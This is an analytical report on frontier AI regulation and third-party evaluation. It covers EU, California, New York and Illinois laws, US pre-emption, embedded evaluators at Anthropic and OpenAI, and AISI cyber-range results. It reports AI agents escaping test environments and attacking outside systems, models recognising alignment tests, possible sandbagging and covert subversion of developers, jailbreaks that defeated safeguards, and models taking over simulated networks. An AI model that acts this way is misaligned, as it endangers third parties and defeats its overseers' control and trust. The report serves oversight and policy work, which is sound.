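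A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico notes that such a broad reading could trigger the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

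The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and the phrase would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But under the official's version, the Act applies only once a model has escaped, so the AI Office may struggle to require a secure test environment beforehand, when it would do the most good.

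### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

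A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must explain in the framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes listed in the law, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

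SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require their involvement. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test, and relies instead on public embarrassment and the company's own written commitments.

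SB 53 covers models in internal use more clearly than the EU's Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models their own staff use, by default every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents". Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, since theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without such harm, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour,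 and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. These protections help with the weakness Virkkunen described, since an engineer may know about an incident that never reached the company's lawyers. But they do not cover every employee, and someone outside the safety teams might be the first to notice a problem.

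California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue, while a 3% fine under EU rules would be $1.5 billion. A single California fine is unlikely to change what such a company does. The law puts pressure on companies mainly through the publicity of a lawsuit and the attorney general's ability to hold them to promises that used to be voluntary.

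### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than California's SB 53. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, which they did in 2026.

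The amended act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. It drops the ban on release and changes the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a faster deadline for incident reports, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to receive the reports and oversee the developers.

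Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. This answers the complaint that companies check their own work, because an outsider checks it even if the company would not have invited one. But an audit differs from a capability test, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without finding out what the model can do. California has dealt with auditors in separate laws.

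| Law | Main check on the developer | Deadlines and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Above 10²⁵ operations: evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports, backed by a regulator that can test, restrict or recall a model | First incident report within 2 to 15 days under the Code; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations: transparency reports; with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework | 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; up to $1 million per violation |
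| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California: published safety framework and a dedicated state office | In force 1 January 2027; 72 hours to report an incident; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

### One incident under the four laws

A fictional developer called Larch has revenue of several billion dollars, sells its model in Europe and has signed the Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that an agent running on the model has stopped obeying its user and permanently wiped the computer systems of a hospital group in Belgium. A patient has been hurt as a result, and the agent is still running.

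Other patients are in danger, so California's 24-hour rule applies. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, Larch must tell an authority that can act on the danger, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency.

Larch must send the EU AI Office a first report by Wednesday 3 March, because the Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must cover what happened, the resulting harm, the model involved and what Larch is doing about it. Deadlines are longer for other kinds of incident: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Larch must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

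Larch must report to the new office at New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Its report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due by 16 March. That report must give the date of the incident, a short plain account of it, the reason it counts as a critical safety incident, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. Illinois's audits start in 2028. From then on, an auditor could ask whether Larch's procedures worked as the company had described them.

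Larch can meet all of these deadlines without telling the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Someone in another country whose hospital uses the same model might therefore learn about the incident from a journalist.

The laws work less well if the facts change slightly. Suppose the agent breaks out of Larch's test environment before release and steals files from another company, but nobody is hurt. The EU's jurisdiction would depend on the disputed reading of the testing exemption. In California, the incident would probably count only if the model deceived Larch to get around its controls. The real incidents of summer 2026 were closer to this version than to the hospital attack.

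### Objections and replies

The complaint about overlapping duties has some merit, since Larch has to send four notices to four bodies in 15 days. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also worried about states defining AI products differently.

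That argument is stronger against AI laws in general than against these four. A business too small to train a model with 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under SB 53, and New York rewrote its law largely to match California's. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. For a company that can afford a frontier training run, four short notices are a small expense. They may be a greater burden on staff, because the people who have to write them are often also trying to stop the incident.

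CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The economist also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concerned frontier safety, so the estimate is little help in judging what SB 53 costs.

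A more serious objection is that these laws may produce documents without making anyone safer. SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a company with modest commitments can comply easily. Ambitious commitments bring more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less. The EU goes further by setting outside standards for evaluation, but it relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

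Supporters reply that a published promise is better than a private one. Outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct, employees can point to it when they object, and a false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. Illinois's audits and the EU's power to run its own tests address the problem of self-reporting more directly, but the audits are more than a year away and the Commission has not announced any test under its new powers. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months and the EU's enforcement powers for four, so there is little evidence yet that either has prevented harm.

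Fixed rules may also become outdated quickly. Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a model may become more capable if it uses more computing power after training. Article 51 therefore directs the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's key definitions every year from 2027.

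The thresholds may be easier to fix than the assumptions behind the laws. The drafters mostly pictured a finished product harming people after release, but within two years the urgent problem was agents escaping from tests. Updating a threshold won't fix that, whereas a voluntary agreement could add containment checks as soon as both sides agreed. The best reply is that a law can set lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and leave the technical detail to a code that experts revise. The EU chose this structure, although it put its testing exemption in the Act itself, which is harder to change than the code.

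### The dispute over federal pre-emption

In the United States, the technology industry has also asked Congress to override the state laws through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration then tried other routes. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)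 reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed each of these moves, arguing that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel state law.

The legal point looks strong, but states can back down before a court decides it. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and the privacy group says the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53. The White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

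Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable argument, particularly about catastrophic risks. A dangerous model is equally dangerous in every state, and officials with access to intelligence are better placed than a state emergency office to judge a biological threat. Fiefia himself accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a freeze on state action. He said of a proposed three-year limit on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

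That freeze first appeared in a House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

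On 23 July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Under section 9(b), states could no longer create "new substantive obligations" for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing statutes would survive, but states could hardly strengthen them.

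On 19 November, Trahan changed course and published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep requiring audits even if Congress required less. Industry would get a national minimum but not the single set of rules it wants, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". She has not released the full text.

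As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on testing or disclosure for frontier models. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a Democratic version would need some Republican support. It would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

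## The case for independent evaluators working inside companies

Government testers usually get access to a model shortly before its release, and most legal duties apply to models that are nearly ready for sale or have already caused harm. Supporters of embedded evaluators want an outsider to start working inside the company much earlier and stay there. That evaluator can follow a model through training, see how staff use it before its release, and check over several months whether the company's monitoring catches bad behaviour.

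They also doubt that public agencies have enough people for this, given staff shortages at bodies such as CISA and the EU AI Office. An understaffed agency can examine a model for a few days or weeks but would struggle to keep a team inside every leading developer all year.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what outsiders miss when they see only the final version of a model. A model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how it responds to an alarm. Nobody can learn about these procedures by questioning the model. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not predict their behaviour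 elsewhere.

Apollo's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, so even a perfect examination of a finished product would have come too late. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in either, since OpenAI's own staff were running the test and didn't prevent it. An evaluator could at least have asked beforehand how OpenAI was containing its agents, and perhaps warned others if the answer was weak. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, since it is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

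### How much access an audit needs

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the technical argument in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Even if a thousand prompts produce no dangerous behaviour, the auditor still knows little about how the model will respond to other prompts.

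White-box access also gives an auditor the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the calculations it makes as it produces an answer. With these, the auditor can work out which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more. If this brings out an ability that seemed absent, the company's safety training probably hid the ability without removing it.

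Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results, because this material helps auditors decide what to test. They propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, and argue that audit reports should state what access the auditor had.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 that shows what deeper access adds. Apollo, which ran the test, led the model to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so a tester who saw only the answers would have found no sign of deliberate underperformance. Apollo could also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of samples, that reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test,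 compared with 0% of the comparison samples. This makes the correct answers weaker evidence of the model's honesty.

But Apollo didn't need to be embedded to find this out. OpenAI says it has made reasoning records available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5. Companies could provide some of the deeper access that Casper and colleagues want without embedding evaluators, although evaluators who visit only occasionally would still miss most of what happens in training.

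In January 2026, researchers named such work "frontier AI auditing" and proposed a way to grade it. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. They argue that it would not be enough for developers to publish more, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

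The AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Readers would be able to use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. Most of the arrangements that companies announced in autumn 2026 look closer to the bottom of this scale than the top, because they last weeks or months and depend heavily on what the company agrees to show.

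### The Accord and its first deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement is voluntary and describes four layers of controls and audits.

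On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss putting the Accord into practice. The news outlet CNA reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards, some in firmer wording than others.

| Layer | What the Accord expects | Milestone | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | "agreed" to the process; "committed" to the standards |
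| Internal checking team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and make sure someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess from outside whether the same controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Board committee | Oversee the work through independent directors, who receive the internal and external reports | Meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | "will aim" |

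The board review is the only milestone that involves checking whether the company has kept its other promises, and it has the weakest wording. A company whose committee doesn't meet in January will have missed a target without breaking an agreement.

The firmer milestones don't require much either. A company can meet the auditor deadline by hiring a firm on 30 December, before the firm has audited anything. Business Standard notes that the Accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. The "minimum internal standards" could therefore be quite different at Google and xAI.

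Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Accord's outside reviewer, who can be an auditor or an evaluator, assesses whether the company's controls are working. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. A company could probably satisfy the Accord with a confirmatory assessment alone. Supporters of embedding evaluators want both, because a company may have followed its own procedures perfectly and still have failed to look for the right problem.

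### Amodei's proposal and METR's team at Anthropic

On 12 September, 17 days before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to improve models more slowly, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

Amodei has supported legal requirements as well as voluntary access. The Decoder reports that earlier in the year he had called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw a model.

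Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

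Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. It encourages its staff to talk to the embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

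Anthropic is developing three levels of access for independent evaluators. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. METR is on the highest level and has similar publication rights to the middle level but much deeper access. Anthropic's work with Accenture, which owns Faculty AI, is at an early stage.

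Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't send them away. The arrangements also differ in scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

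Experience at OpenAI suggests he has a point. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team that stays for months has more time but also gets new material every month, and private evaluators are short of people for the same reasons as agencies.

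### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that investigates how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the work as a pilot. The main terms come from OpenAI's and the evaluators' own announcements.

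| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, plus training, test and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's general protocol on publication and disclosure |
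| Transluce | Review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the model's internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which evaluators try to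 verify or disprove specific safety claims. Readers can then see which claim failed, but the evaluators may miss a danger that none of the claims covers.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions, but within a narrower scope. It can decide what to look for, but its assessment covers only one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee has. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

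Goodfire's role resembles consulting more than auditing, as Mowshowitz points out. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a contractor who helps engineers fix a training run isn't well placed to tell the public whether the engineers did a good job.

The access falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

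OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A pilot is a sensible way to start something nobody has done before, but assessors who can't read informal messages will find it hard to learn about worries that engineers leave out of official documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz says the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier promise, and fears that OpenAI is retreating from it.

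### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Both companies chose their own evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve individual team members. A company has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but vetting also lets it avoid evaluators with a reputation for harsh reports.

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. According to the marketing blog Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier rules for outside testing allow the company to pay assessors in money or subsidised computing power, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to please the company.

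Refusing payment doesn't fully remove the problem. A non-profit that studies frontier models needs access to them, and only a handful of companies can provide it. If METR publishes something damaging about Anthropic, it may keep its funding but might not be invited back. With Goodfire, the concern is a possible acquisition. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor's judgment could suffer if it thought another offer might come.

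Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, also sold Enron lucrative consulting services. After Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same client, and required a committee of independent directors to hire and supervise the auditors. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms.

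In the American solution, companies still pay for their audits, but the executives under review no longer choose the auditor, and someone checks the auditor's work. The Accord borrows part of this by having an independent board committee receive the external reports. But the signatories did not promise to let that committee choose the auditor, and no public body inspects the evaluators of frontier models.

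AI evaluation lacks two other features of financial auditing. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the dismissal and find another, whereas OpenAI could let its pilot end without appointing new evaluators. Financial auditors also compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, but an AI evaluator who finds a worrying behaviour has no agreed standard for how much of it is acceptable.

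### Who can stop a finding from reaching the public

For years, companies have overseen what outside evaluators publish about them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded terms under which evaluators could publish after a company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text, and the company wrote its own summary of the main findings. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the new evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

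Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. The first major test of these terms came three weeks after the announcement, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

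METR also said that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which goes beyond the narrow categories announced in October. Readers therefore had to take much of the report on trust. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a real improvement on a report where readers can't tell what is missing, but it doesn't let another expert check the reasoning. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

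OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

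The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark or a mistaken memory. It also makes the company's confirmation matter most when no written record exists, which is when talking to employees is most useful.

### California's auditor laws

California's new laws SB 813 and AB 1405 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This is the closest American equivalent so far to the public oversight of financial auditors, although validating an auditor is a smaller task than inspecting its work year after year.

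Validating auditors helps ensure they are competent. A company shouldn't be able to satisfy a regulator or its own board by hiring a friendly consultant who knows little about AI. Validation does less to ensure independence, because a validated auditor may still depend on the developer under review for its contract and access. The details of any conflict-of-interest rules therefore matter more than whether a list of validated auditors exists.

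The laws could have more effect when combined with duties elsewhere. Illinois's annual audits will need auditors whom others trust. In Europe, a company claiming the Code of Practice's exception for a lack of qualified evaluators would be harder to believe if California had already validated several.

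## Does outside testing find what developers miss?

Voluntary testing, legal duties and embedded evaluators are of little use unless outsiders find problems that a developer's own staff missed. Governments and companies have published enough cases to check whether this happens, but most accounts leave out what the developer already knew.

An outside test can measure how dangerous a model is, find a weakness that the developer then fixes, or give the developer a reason to delay or restrict a release. A test that does one of these may not help with the others.

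### The first joint tests

The British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. Their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, according to AISI. The institutes had tested both models before release but published the results after customers had started using them.

The institutes compared each model with earlier ones. In one part of the evaluation of OpenAI's o1, the American institute used 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. This probably didn't surprise Anthropic much, since similar tricks worked on other models at the time.

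These evaluations showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together. Neither institute claimed to have found a serious danger that the developer had missed.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The evidence improved in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in their safeguards.

OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's computer session. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. This is probably the clearest published case of outsiders finding something a developer had missed. Since OpenAI could fix the flaws so quickly, it presumably would have done so earlier if it had known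 about them.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic said that the institutes had found several weaknesses in its safeguards, one of which led it to restructure them.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and a fixed problem reflects better on them than one that is still open. They would be unlikely to include a weakness they had chosen not to fix.

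AISI has since published a broader measure. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from AISI's reports.

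AISI exposed a real weakness in GPT-5.5 with the April 2026 jailbreak, but it could not properly test the final version, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI's fix worked. According to Transformer, OpenAI said its other outside testers had confirmed that this version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but the public has no evidence of this beyond OpenAI's statement.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which suggests that its testers are good at their job. The evidence would be stronger if AISI also published how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the developers already knew about and how many they fixed.

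### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI has published far more about what models can do than about how their safeguards fail. To test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over.

One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a higher one would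 probably have raised its score.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

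OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of 95 narrower hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But AISI's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert tasks, so these figures don't show which model was better.

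In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so it took only a month for a model to complete both ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

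The simulated company does sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth.

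The fastest run took just over five hours, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Besides the lack of safeguards and human defenders, AISI listed several caveats:

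- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords.

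The router error matters most. AISI had meant to test whether a model could get into the network and then take it over, but because of the error, the result mainly concerns the takeover. AISI's own review missed the error, so outside testers overlook things too. The next version will test models starting both from inside the network and from outside it.

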